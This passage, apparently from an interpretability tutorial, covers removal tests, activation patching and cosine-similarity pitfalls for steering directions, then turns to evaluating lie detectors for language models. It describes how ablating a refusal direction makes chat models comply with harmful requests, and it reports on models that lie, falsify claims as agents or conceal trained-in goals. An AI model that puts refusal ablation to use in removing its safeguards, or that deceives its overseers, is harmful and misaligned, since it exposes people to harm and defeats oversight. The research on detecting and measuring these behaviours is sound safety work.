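Removal tests grew out of doubts about probing. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues asked whether BERT, an early language model, uses the grammatical information that probes can read from it. In a method they called amnesic probing, they trained a classifier for a property, removed the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeated this until no linear classifier succeeded. They measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model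 relied on it.

The repetition is necessary because removing a probe's direction usually leaves some of the concept behind. In the last section's two-coordinate example, the mean difference was d = (2, 0) and the best detector was w = (0.8, −0.6). Ablating w leaves a mean difference of

(2, 0) − 1.6 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.72, 0.96)

and a new probe could still detect the concept with an AUROC of 0.63. Ablating the mean difference itself makes the two group averages equal in one step.

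LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, also makes the averages equal but changes the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, the formula is

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d

where μ is the average of all the activations and w = Σ⁻¹d is the Fisher discriminant. LEACE measures the concept with the best detector and then subtracts it along the mean difference. In the example, ordinary ablation sets the first coordinate to zero and so also erases the effect of formality on it. LEACE removes the concept from the first coordinate but leaves the part that the second coordinate predicts, which is the part due to formality.

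In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied removal tests to the behaviour of chat models. They computed mean differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing one such direction at every layer and token made the model comply with harmful requests that it normally refuses, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The result is persuasive because the same direction passed both tests, but the researchers had selected it from candidates at every layer and several tokens, based on how well adding and removing each one worked on validation prompts. A direction from a layer chosen for detection may do worse on these tests.

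An ablation test needs prompts that often produce the behaviour without intervention, since a rate of 3% can fall very little. The researcher runs each prompt twice, once normally and once with h replaced by h − (v·h)v at every layer and token. Removing the direction at only one layer is a weaker test, because later layers can write it back into the residual stream.

Ablating a random direction is an even weaker control than steering with one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, removing a random direction takes away about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so any change in the model's output would be surprising. A fairer control is to remove the direction of an unrelated concept, chosen so that activations have about as large a component along it as along the direction being tested.

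The researcher must also check that the model still works after removing a direction. Kocielnik and colleagues removed their twelve cue directions from the models' activations while the models filled in questionnaires. Steering then had almost no effect, whereas removing twelve random directions left 99% of the effect. This is weaker evidence that steering depends on those cues than it looks, because removing them also shifted the unsteered models' answers. The removal may simply have disrupted the models' ability to give numerical answers.

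Running the same prompts twice allows for a tighter confidence interval. Let n be the number of prompts, b the number on which the behaviour stops after ablation, and c the number on which it starts. The fall in the rate is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests. After ablation, it complies with 34 of those 180 and refuses 6 of the other 20. The refusal rate falls by 28/200, or 14 points, with a standard error of 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 20 points. If the counts were 10 and 8 instead of 34 and 6, the fall would be one point, with an interval from −3 to 5. That null result would still rule out a fall of more than about 5 points. For rates close to 0 or 100%, or for small samples, Newcombe's interval is more accurate than the formula used here.

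### Why a null result can mislead

If the behaviour survives ablation, the model may still use the concept. Later layers may rebuild the signal from other features and store it along a different direction, even when the original direction is removed at every layer. A researcher can check for this by training a new probe on later layers with the ablation running. If it detects the concept on held-out texts as well as a probe trained without the ablation, the ablation hasn't removed the information that the later layers need.

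The risk-taking study offers some evidence that later layers do create such components. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the instruction directions from the own-choice vectors before steering with them, steering kept about 92% of its effect on the games. Only 40% remained when they instead removed the same directions from the activations at every layer. The own-choice vectors barely contained the instruction directions, but part of the vectors' effect passed through those directions later in the network.

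A model may also have several copies of a signal from the start. When the other families that shift questionnaire answers were removed from the risk-description vectors one at a time, an average of 72% of the effect remained, but removing them all at once left only 7%. Testing them only individually would have made each look unimportant.

Another problem is that a reading of zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose harmful requests have an average reading of −5 along a refusal direction and harmless ones −8. Ablation moves every reading to 0, which is further from the harmless average than the harmful requests were to begin with, so it could make refusal more likely. Moving each reading to the harmless average r avoids this:

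h′ = h − (v·h − r)v

### Directions that detect and steer but fail when removed

In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher reported running all three tests on the same directions. The researcher derived directions for refusal and sycophancy using both a mean difference and a logistic probe, then removed each direction and counted how often the behaviour still occurred.

| Model and layer | Behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the probe's direction |
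|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, layer 12 | Refusal | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Gemma 2, layer 18 | Refusal | Raises it by 3 points | Reduces it |
| Llama 3, layer 12 | Sycophancy | Reduces it | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, layer 14 | Refusal | Fails | Fails at 3 of 4 training checkpoints |

According to the post, detection reached an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every model and behaviour, and steering had an effect in every case. But four of the eight removals failed, and neither method was consistently better. The failure of the Mistral mean difference is less interesting than the others, because its own AUROC was 0.49, which means it didn't detect refusal in the first place.

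The researcher's explanation is that a mean difference can contain a confound, such as formality or prompt length, that also accounts for much of the variation in activations within each group. Removing the direction then mostly removes the confound. To test this, the researcher removed the first principal component of the within-group variation and recomputed the mean difference. In Gemma, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.54 with the old one, and removing it cut refusals by 17 points. In Llama, the correction barely changed either direction (cosine similarities of at least 0.92).

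This explanation fits the Gemma result, but the misplaced zero described above could also make removal backfire. Resetting the readings to the harmless average would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The post's rule is to use the ordinary mean difference if the cosine is at least 0.80, and the corrected one otherwise. Across 22 combinations of model, behaviour and checkpoint, the rule found a direction that worked in all 17 cases where one existed, and gave a warning in the other five. However, the researcher chose the threshold on the same data, so this result is weak evidence that the rule will work on new models. The experiment also covers only two behaviours. Its table is good evidence that a direction can detect and steer a behaviour without being necessary for it, but not of how often this happens.

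### A truth direction that the answer doesn't need

Truth probes can also track a concept along a direction that the model doesn't use to answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41 to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true", but the paper concludes that the persona doesn't change the answers by changing these readings.

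Ghosh tested this by removing the truth directions, which reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%. For example, suppose a model affirms 5% of the falsehoods normally, 65% as the scholar, and 61% as the scholar with the truth directions removed. The persona's effect has fallen from 60 percentage points to 56, or by about 7%, so nearly all of it works through something other than those directions.

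A probe at the token where the model gives its answer did little better. Its readings correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when a small amount of fine-tuning produced the persona. He is fairly confident of the effect across model families but less sure of the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes.

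Truth probes may measure something other than what the persona endorses. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. In that study, a probe that separated claims people of an era believed from claims that even they considered false was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. If Ghosh's models also represent endorsement of period beliefs along a separate direction, removing the truth direction would not affect that endorsement.

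The persona may also change the directions. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed vectors for traits such as assertiveness under different personas and found that a trait's representation changes with the persona. A truth direction found without a persona could therefore be the wrong one to ablate when the model is playing the scholar. A useful follow-up would be to find the direction again under that persona and repeat the ablation.

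### Activation patching

Steering and ablation move activations to values that may never occur naturally. Activation patching avoids much of this by copying values from a real run. It needs two prompts that match token for token except for the feature under study, such as the NormBank pair in which either a chef or an engineer cooks on a boat. The researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the engineer prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and token with the one from the chef prompt.

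Let m be the model's preference for "expected" over "taboo", measured as the difference between the two answers' scores. The share of the effect that passes through the copied activation is

(m after patching − m for the engineer) / (m for the chef − m for the engineer)

If the three values are 1, −2 and 4, in that order, the share is 3/6, or 50%. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where information about the role affects the answer.

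Copying the whole activation tests a place in the network, not a direction. To test a direction v, the researcher copies only the reading along it:

h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h)v

where h* is the activation from the other run. For example, take h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which give a reading of 2.6. If the other run's reading is 4.1, the patch adds 1.5v and gives (3.9, 2.2). Unlike steering, this needs no choice of strength, and unlike ablation, it doesn't assume that zero means the concept is absent. Copying from the chef run into the engineer run tests whether the chef's reading is enough to change the answer. Copying the other way tests whether the chef prompt's answer needs it.

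Patching a direction can still produce a false positive, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose that direction a differs between the two runs but later layers ignore it, while direction b strongly affects the answer but doesn't differ between the runs. Neither explains why the answers differ. Now patch along v = (a + b)/√2, with a and b perpendicular. If the runs differ by δ along a, their readings along v differ by δ/√2, and the patch adds

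(δ/√2) × (a + b)/√2 = (δ/2)a + (δ/2)b

The second part pushes the activation along b and changes the answer, even though the activation's component along b was the same in both original runs. A trained or optimised direction can easily be a mixture like this. One can check for this by patching the whole activation at the same place. If that changes the answer much less than patching along v does, patching along v probably affects the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

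Like ablation, patching can miss a signal that the model stores in several places. It also requires matched runs, which aren't available for many questions. For example, an honest answer and a deceptive answer that a model has written itself will rarely line up token by token, so researchers usually have to rely on steering and ablation instead.

### Combining the results

The table applies only if each "yes" reflects an effect on held-out prompts that is larger than the controls' effects, with side effects below the limit. For each "no", the interval around the estimated effect must be narrow enough to exclude a large effect.

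| Detects | Steers | Behaviour weakens when removed | Most likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses the direction on prompts like these | Patching, then prompts of a different kind |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model has other routes to the behaviour, later layers rebuild the signal, or the direction is partly a confound | Remove several directions together, and train a fresh probe on later layers |
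| Yes | No | Yes | The model needs the direction, but it isn't enough by itself, or the behaviour is already near its maximum | Other tokens, and prompts where the behaviour is neither rare nor certain |
| Yes | No | No | The direction follows the concept without affecting the behaviour | The mean difference at an earlier layer, or use the direction only as a detector |
| No | Yes | Yes | The direction affects how the model produces its answer, for example the choice of a letter | Detection at the answer token, and options in swapped order |
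| No | Yes | No | The push forces the output by a route that the model doesn't normally take, as an optimised vector can | Free text, and a vector computed from a contrast set |
| No | No | Yes | Removal damages something general that the behaviour needs | Accuracy on unrelated tasks, and removal of directions with equally large readings |
| No | No | No | There is no sign of the concept along this direction | A positive control, then other layers and tokens |

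## Comparing directions with cosine similarity

A researcher who has a sycophancy direction and a dishonesty direction from the same layer can compute the cosine between them to help judge whether they represent the same thing. This takes one line of code and no new runs of the model, but the result is easy to misread because a cosine of 0.4 can be strong evidence of a shared concept, a by-product of how the researcher built the contrast sets, or a result of chance.

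### What counts as a large cosine

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction, written as a unit vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, which gives the standard deviation of 1/√d.

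Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.02. A cosine of 0.12 is six times that, so two random directions would almost never reach it, but the similarity is still small. The angle between the directions is 83 degrees, and only 1.4% (0.12²) of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

For real directions, 1/√d is too low a bar, because activations vary much more along some axes than others. If they vary independently along perpendicular axes with variances s₁², s₂² and so on, the standard deviation is approximately 1/√D, where

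D = (s₁² + s₂² + …)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …)

D equals d when all the variances are equal. If 10 of 4,096 axes have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, D is only about 250, and the standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.063.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the spread of cosine similarities in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, using what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream at unrelated tokens. The standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the 1/√d expected for random directions. Mean differences can have a far wider spread. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared directions for sycophancy and lying with 500 permutations of the data. In Llama-3.1-8B the cosine was 0.44, and 5% of the permutations gave 0.38 or more. If the standard deviation were 1/√d, a cosine of 0.44 would be 28 standard deviations above chance.

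The chance level for cosine similarity should come from the study's own data. Researchers can estimate it by shuffling the labels in both contrast sets, recomputing both directions and taking their cosine, then repeating this a few hundred times. This requires only arithmetic on saved activations. If the contrast sets are very small, researchers can use random splits of neutral text instead.

### What two directions share by construction

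Activations from one layer usually share a large component, whatever the text. Suppose two activations share a component of length 10, and each also has its own component of length 1. These two small components are at right angles to the shared one and to each other. The cosine between the activations is 100/101, or 0.99, but subtracting the shared component reduces it to 0. Even if the small components pointed in opposite directions, the cosine before subtraction would be 99/101, or 0.98.

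*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two quick measures of this offset: the average cosine between randomly paired activations, and the length of the average activation divided by the average activation length. In the example, these are about 0.99 and 0.995. The offset varies widely between models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports values from 0.49 to 0.997 across twelve models, so the same raw cosine can mean very different things in two of them.

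The offset also makes longer texts look more alike. Suppose each token's activation has a common part of length 10 and an independent part of length 10. Averaging over n tokens shrinks the independent part by a factor of √n, so the cosine between two unrelated texts is 100/(100 + 100/n). That is 0.50 for one token, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes this effect and gives a case involving Python code where it reversed the conclusion.

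Centring removes the offset by subtracting an average activation. Mean differences don't need centring because the subtraction has already cancelled the offset. Raw activations and group averages should be centred on an average from a broad set of texts. If a researcher instead centres a few concept vectors on their own average, the centred vectors add up to zero whatever the concepts are, so two concepts always have a cosine of −1. With k concepts whose centred vectors are equally long, the cosines between different concepts average −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three concepts.

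Sharing negative examples can also raise the cosine similarity between two mean-difference vectors. If a sycophancy vector and a dishonesty vector both subtract the same group of honest answers, anything peculiar to that group appears in both. If the vectors contain only the peculiarities of the three groups, and these are equal in length and at right angles to each other, the cosine is 0.5. Shuffling the labels won't reveal this, so each direction needs its own negative examples.

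A shared format can raise cosine similarity even more. In the earlier answer-letter example, the concept part of the vector had length 1 and the letter part had length 3. If vectors for two unrelated concepts had these same lengths and shared the letter part, their cosine similarity would be 9/10.

### How well a direction agrees with itself

A low cosine may only mean that the directions are noisy. Two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of a contrast set will have a cosine below 1, so two noisy directions can't be expected to reach 1 either. Measuring this split-half agreement shows roughly how high a cosine to expect. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked models to judge diabetes risk while varying how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. If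 the models stored the severity of the two errors as mirror images, a direction fitted on one side should have reversed when transferred to the other. It didn't, but noise alone can obscure such a reversal, so the result is more convincing if each direction has high split-half agreement.

If r is the cosine between the two halves, then the reliability of the direction from all the data is

ρ = 2r / (1 + r)

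and for two directions with reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂,

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies these formulas to correlations, but they also hold for mean differences when the noise in the two contrast sets is independent. If the split-half cosines are 0.5 and 0.6, the reliabilities are 0.67 and 0.75, and even identical concepts would have a measured cosine of only about 0.71. A measured cosine of 0.5 would then correspond to a true cosine of about 0.71.

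Averaging r over many random splits works best, with all versions of a question kept in the same half. The correction is of little use when the halves agree poorly. If both directions have a split-half cosine of 0.1, it multiplies the measured cosine and its noise by 5.5. Collecting more examples works better in that case.

### When the coordinates are arbitrary

Using cosine similarity also assumes that the model's coordinates have meaningful relative scales. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this assumption can fail completely. They studied linear recommender models, which give each user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

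Suppose a model represents two items as (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user as (6, 2). The dot products, which are the model's predictions, are 8 and 4, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the items' first coordinate by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 changes the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2, 2). The dot products are still 8 and 4, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, it doesn't favour either version. For one such model, Steck and colleagues find a scaling that makes the cosine between any two different items 0.

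Whether this can happen depends on the training objective. When Steck and colleagues penalised large user vectors and large item vectors separately, the vectors could no longer be rescaled freely and the cosines were unique, though not necessarily good measures of similarity. The proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but didn't test any.

In a transformer, whether cosine similarity is meaningful depends on where the vectors come from. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another by taking their dot product. Yao and colleagues point out that in ordinary dot-product attention, applying any invertible linear transformation to the queries and the matching inverse to the keys leaves the model's computation unchanged. This can change the cosine between two keys, so that cosine is not evidence about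 the model's function. This particular freedom doesn't apply to the residual stream, where most researchers compute their directions. Even there, a cosine describes only one trained set of weights, and a general claim would need similar values in models from several training runs.

The same freedom appears at the output, where word scores are also dot products. Park and colleagues look for a way of measuring angles that respects meaning. They require concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They add the assumption that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept says little about another. One measure that fits is the causal inner product,

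⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. In a Llama 2 model, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular by this measure. The exceptions mostly made sense. Capitalisation overlapped with several language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises its nouns.

Many such inner products meet the conditions, and Park and colleagues have no principle for preferring this one. They also leave the middle layers, where most steering happens, to future work. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises the more serious objection that the perpendicularity results in later work in this line are trivial in high-dimensional spaces and appear even where they shouldn't. Multiplying by C⁻¹ evens out the spread of the word vectors, and evenly spread vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *When Language Representations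 Interact* finds that language contrasts are largely separable under the same kind of measure, and the same worry applies, so the pairs that are not perpendicular are better evidence than the pairs that are.

### Comparing what two probes read

For two probes in a middle layer, one can compare their readings instead of their weights. If Σ is the covariance of the activations over some set of texts, the covariance-weighted cosine, or Mahalanobis cosine, is

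uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' readings on those texts. Suppose the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the coordinates are independent, with variances 100 and 1, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. The probes give similar readings on most texts because the coordinate on which they disagree varies much less than the other. Changing the units of a coordinate doesn't change the weighted cosine.

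Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained truth probes on different kinds of statement in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each probe on the other kinds. The weighted cosine between each probe and one trained on the kind being tested accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, and the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. The data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most of a probe's coordinates affect its ordinary cosine much more than its outputs.

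Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated this in three models with 24 datasets, some of which had nothing to do with truth. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. They also derive the relationship. If the gap between the two groups' average readings is s standard deviations, then for normally distributed readings and equal groups the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as before, and

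weighted cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

This formula assumes that the best possible probe separates the groups very well. The AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine is 0.45 when s = 1, and they are 0.92 and 0.71 when s = 2. As s increases, both flatten at about the same rate, so 0.5 + 0.56 × the weighted cosine gives the AUROC to within about 0.03 in both cases.

The relationship is weaker when the reference probe is a mean difference (79% of the variation) or when Σ leaves out the gap between the groups (83%). The method also needs labelled examples from the target domain to train the reference probe. A researcher who has those labels could test the first probe on them directly, so the method is mainly useful for explaining why a probe failed to transfer.

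Before comparing a probe with a mean difference, a researcher should multiply the probe's weights by Σ, as described earlier. In the two-coordinate example, this step raises the cosine between the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference from 0.8 to 1.

Two concepts can share a direction even when their probes have a low cosine similarity. Suppose one probe is g + 3s₁ and another is g + 3s₂, where g, s₁ and s₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.1, but g may detect both concepts. In the truthfulness study, for example, truth probes trained on ordinary statements barely detected sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on everything together detected both.

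### Subspaces and whole layers

Some concepts need several directions, as when a model represents the days of the week in a circle. Principal angles compare the subspaces that two such sets of directions span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of these angles. For example, two walls that meet in a corner of a room have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees.

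The chance level is higher for subspaces than for single directions, because the procedure searches for the closest match. For two random 50-dimensional subspaces in 2,304 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.29, an angle of 73 degrees. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.14 between random matrices on a related measure of overlap. It also computes a separate baseline weighted by real activations, since unrelated matrices can overlap more when the data occupy few dimensions.

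To compare two whole layers, researchers often use centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Run both on the same n texts, centre the activations, and arrange them in matrices X and Y with one row per text. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine between two tables, one for each layer, that list the dot product of every pair of texts. The layers can therefore have different widths or come from different models.

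CKA changes if someone stretches one axis, and this sensitivity is useful when there are few texts. Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish representations at all once they have at least as many dimensions as there are texts, provided the activation matrices have full rank. With 500 texts and 4,096 dimensions, that rules out canonical correlation analysis, another common choice. However, high-variance directions dominate CKA, which is a drawback for studying a single concept. A concept responsible for 0.1% of the variance could disappear from one layer and leave the score almost unchanged.

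| Measure | What it compares | What doesn't affect it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Two directions of the same kind in one layer | Their lengths | Shared offsets, noise and arbitrary scales |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | Two probes on a given set of texts | Units and other linear changes of coordinates | A different set of texts can give a different answer |
| Causal inner product | Two concepts at the model's output | Linear changes of coordinates | Nearly all pairs look perpendicular |
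| Principal angles | Two subspaces | Which directions describe each subspace | The smallest angle is well below 90 degrees by chance |
| Linear CKA | Two layers or models | Rotation and overall scale | Misses concepts with little variance |

### Perfect detection at 83 degrees

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling direction predicts if a behaviour can be steered, using two behaviours in Gemma-2-2B. Being able to predict this from the angle would save a lot of work.

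The first was output format. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always put it inside a code fence, the marks that set off code in a chat window. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output vector for the fence from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished fenced from unfenced answers, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the fence every time without harming the answers. None of 100 random directions did this.

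The second behaviour was hallucination, tested with 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe distinguished the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things.

One experiment compared directions for detection and control. The word-based detector, which detected fake questions, was the direction for words that begin cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately", minus the direction for words that begin confident ones, such as "Paris". The control direction was refusing words minus compliant ones, and its cosine with the word-based detector was 0.12. The mean difference between activations on fake and real questions also detected perfectly, but its cosine was −0.06 with the control direction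 and 0.11 with the word-based detector. Steering with the mean difference made the model invent more answers, while steering with the word-based detector cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

The model tended to copy the name in the question, which caused part of the trouble. Near the end of the network, it predicted "Nor" with about 99% probability for the Norlandia question. The detection direction also lowered the scores of refusal words and raised the score of "The", a typical start to an invented answer.

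The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested, from 1 to 9 billion parameters, and practically the same in Gemma before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining already separates detecting from acting. The word lists offer a simpler explanation for at least some of it. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. The detection lists have five words each and the control lists have four, so a shared word contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product. If all the word vectors were perpendicular and of length 1, the total would be 0.05 and the cosine would be

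0.05 / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11

Using the same lists in every model would then produce a similar small cosine each time.

They also tried steering with a direction partway between the two:

v = cos(15°) × detection direction + sin(15°) × the part of the control direction perpendicular to it

Steering with the direction rotated by 15 degrees raised refusals on new questions from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as a fictitious treaty. It caused one false alarm on 55 real questions. The test had a baseline without steering but did not try the unrotated direction. In a pilot with 20 fake questions, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees produced refusal rates of 80% to 90%, compared with 60% without steering. The results show that steering in this plane works, but not that the 15-degree rotation improved it.

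The angle between the detection and control directions failed as a predictor. When Galeone and colleagues built the format detector from activations, its cosine with the format control direction was also near chance, although format was easy to steer. The apparent cosine of 1 had come from using the same vector for detection and control. Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every fake question without steering. Two perfect detectors can also be nearly perpendicular to each other, so there is no single detection direction from which to measure the angle.

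The *control* directions did differ in how well they worked as detectors, with an AUROC of about 1 for format and about 0.7 for hallucination. This could become a useful test, but two behaviours are too few to establish it. Cosine can also measure agreement among the pairs in a contrast set, as discussed in the last section, and that measure has a better record of predicting which behaviours can be steered.

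### One direction, several behaviours

Even a cosine of 1 doesn't guarantee that two vectors have the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. The four steering vectors differ only in length, so any two of them have a cosine of 1. Changing the length changes the model's behaviour, whereas the usual view is that a longer vector produces more of the same concept.

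In his second counterexample, he finds two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. If the two vectors were equally long and perpendicular, their sum would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so a researcher looking only at angles would expect a mixture of the first two behaviours.

One objection is that these vectors may be unlike anything the model produces when it reads ordinary text, because they were optimised specifically to produce this strange behaviour. A mean difference at least comes from activations the model actually produced.

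Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call mean differences, or the features of sparse autoencoders, more natural than optimised vectors. He argues that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples. He accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really be linear, but he objects to the habit of assuming that they are.

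The counterexamples refute the claim that every direction has one meaning at all strengths. They don't show how often a direction's meaning changes with strength when nobody designed it to. A vector that steers well also isn't necessarily natural. One possible definition counts a steering vector as natural only if the steered activations stay within the range that ordinary texts produce. A researcher can check a mean difference for Hewitt's first effect by steering at several strengths and reading the outputs to see whether the behaviour grows stronger or turns into something else.

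## Studying deception

A language model lies when it states something it believes to be false. A false statement that the model believes is a mistake, even though it misinforms the user just as much. To test a lie detector, a researcher therefore needs examples where both the model's statement and its belief are known. The belief is much harder to establish than the statement, which is in the text, and getting the belief wrong can make a detector look far better or worse than it is.

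### Establishing what the model believes

Suppose a test set has 100 honest answers and 100 answers labeled as lies, but in 40 of those labeled as lies the model believes what it says. A perfect lie detector would flag only the 60 real lies. It would be scored as catching 60% of the lies, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged) would be 80%. A detector that flagged false statements instead would score 100% on the same data.

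Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief. The fact may appear explicitly in the conversation, as when a tool returns a result that the model then misreports. The model may give the right answer reliably once the researcher removes the pressure to lie. Or the model's training may have required the belief, as with a well-known fact or a goal that researchers trained into it. Anyone who reads the conversation can spot a misreported tool result, but the same denial of a hidden goal could be true or a lie, depending on the model.

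None of this evidence is conclusive. Removing the pressure shows only what the model says in a different conversation, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda found in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts its earlier answer may then be honest both times. Role-play is also ambiguous, because a model told to act as a flat-earther may just be following an instruction. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model's default assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They chose this definition because the user sees the same false content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

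Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. This is narrower than lying. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. To distinguish strategic deception from a reflex, a researcher can vary what the model knows about the other person's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Most studies only look at lying, which doesn't require any claim about intent.

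Nobody has found a way to test lie detectors without circularity. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some method already exposes, and the remaining lies are probably harder to detect.

### The instruction-pair probe and its correction

Much of the recent work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a model a system prompt telling it to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by simple factual statements presented as its own writing. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the statement is the same under both prompts and that the probe ignores its last five tokens. The probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the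 next word, "largest" or "smallest", so the only difference it can use comes from the prompt. The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues reimplemented the method, they could reproduce this figure only by copying a step in the released code that differed from the paper. In the paper, an answer's score is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be a value that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. With the threshold set as the paper describes, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a set of role-playing scenarios.

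One possible reason for such a large drop is that pooling gives long answers more weight. If 2% of ordinary answers are short and score highly throughout, they might contribute only 0.2% of the tokens. They would then have little effect on the pooled threshold, but the corrected threshold would have to rise until it excluded half of them. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

Detection rates at strict thresholds are generally sensitive to small changes in the threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

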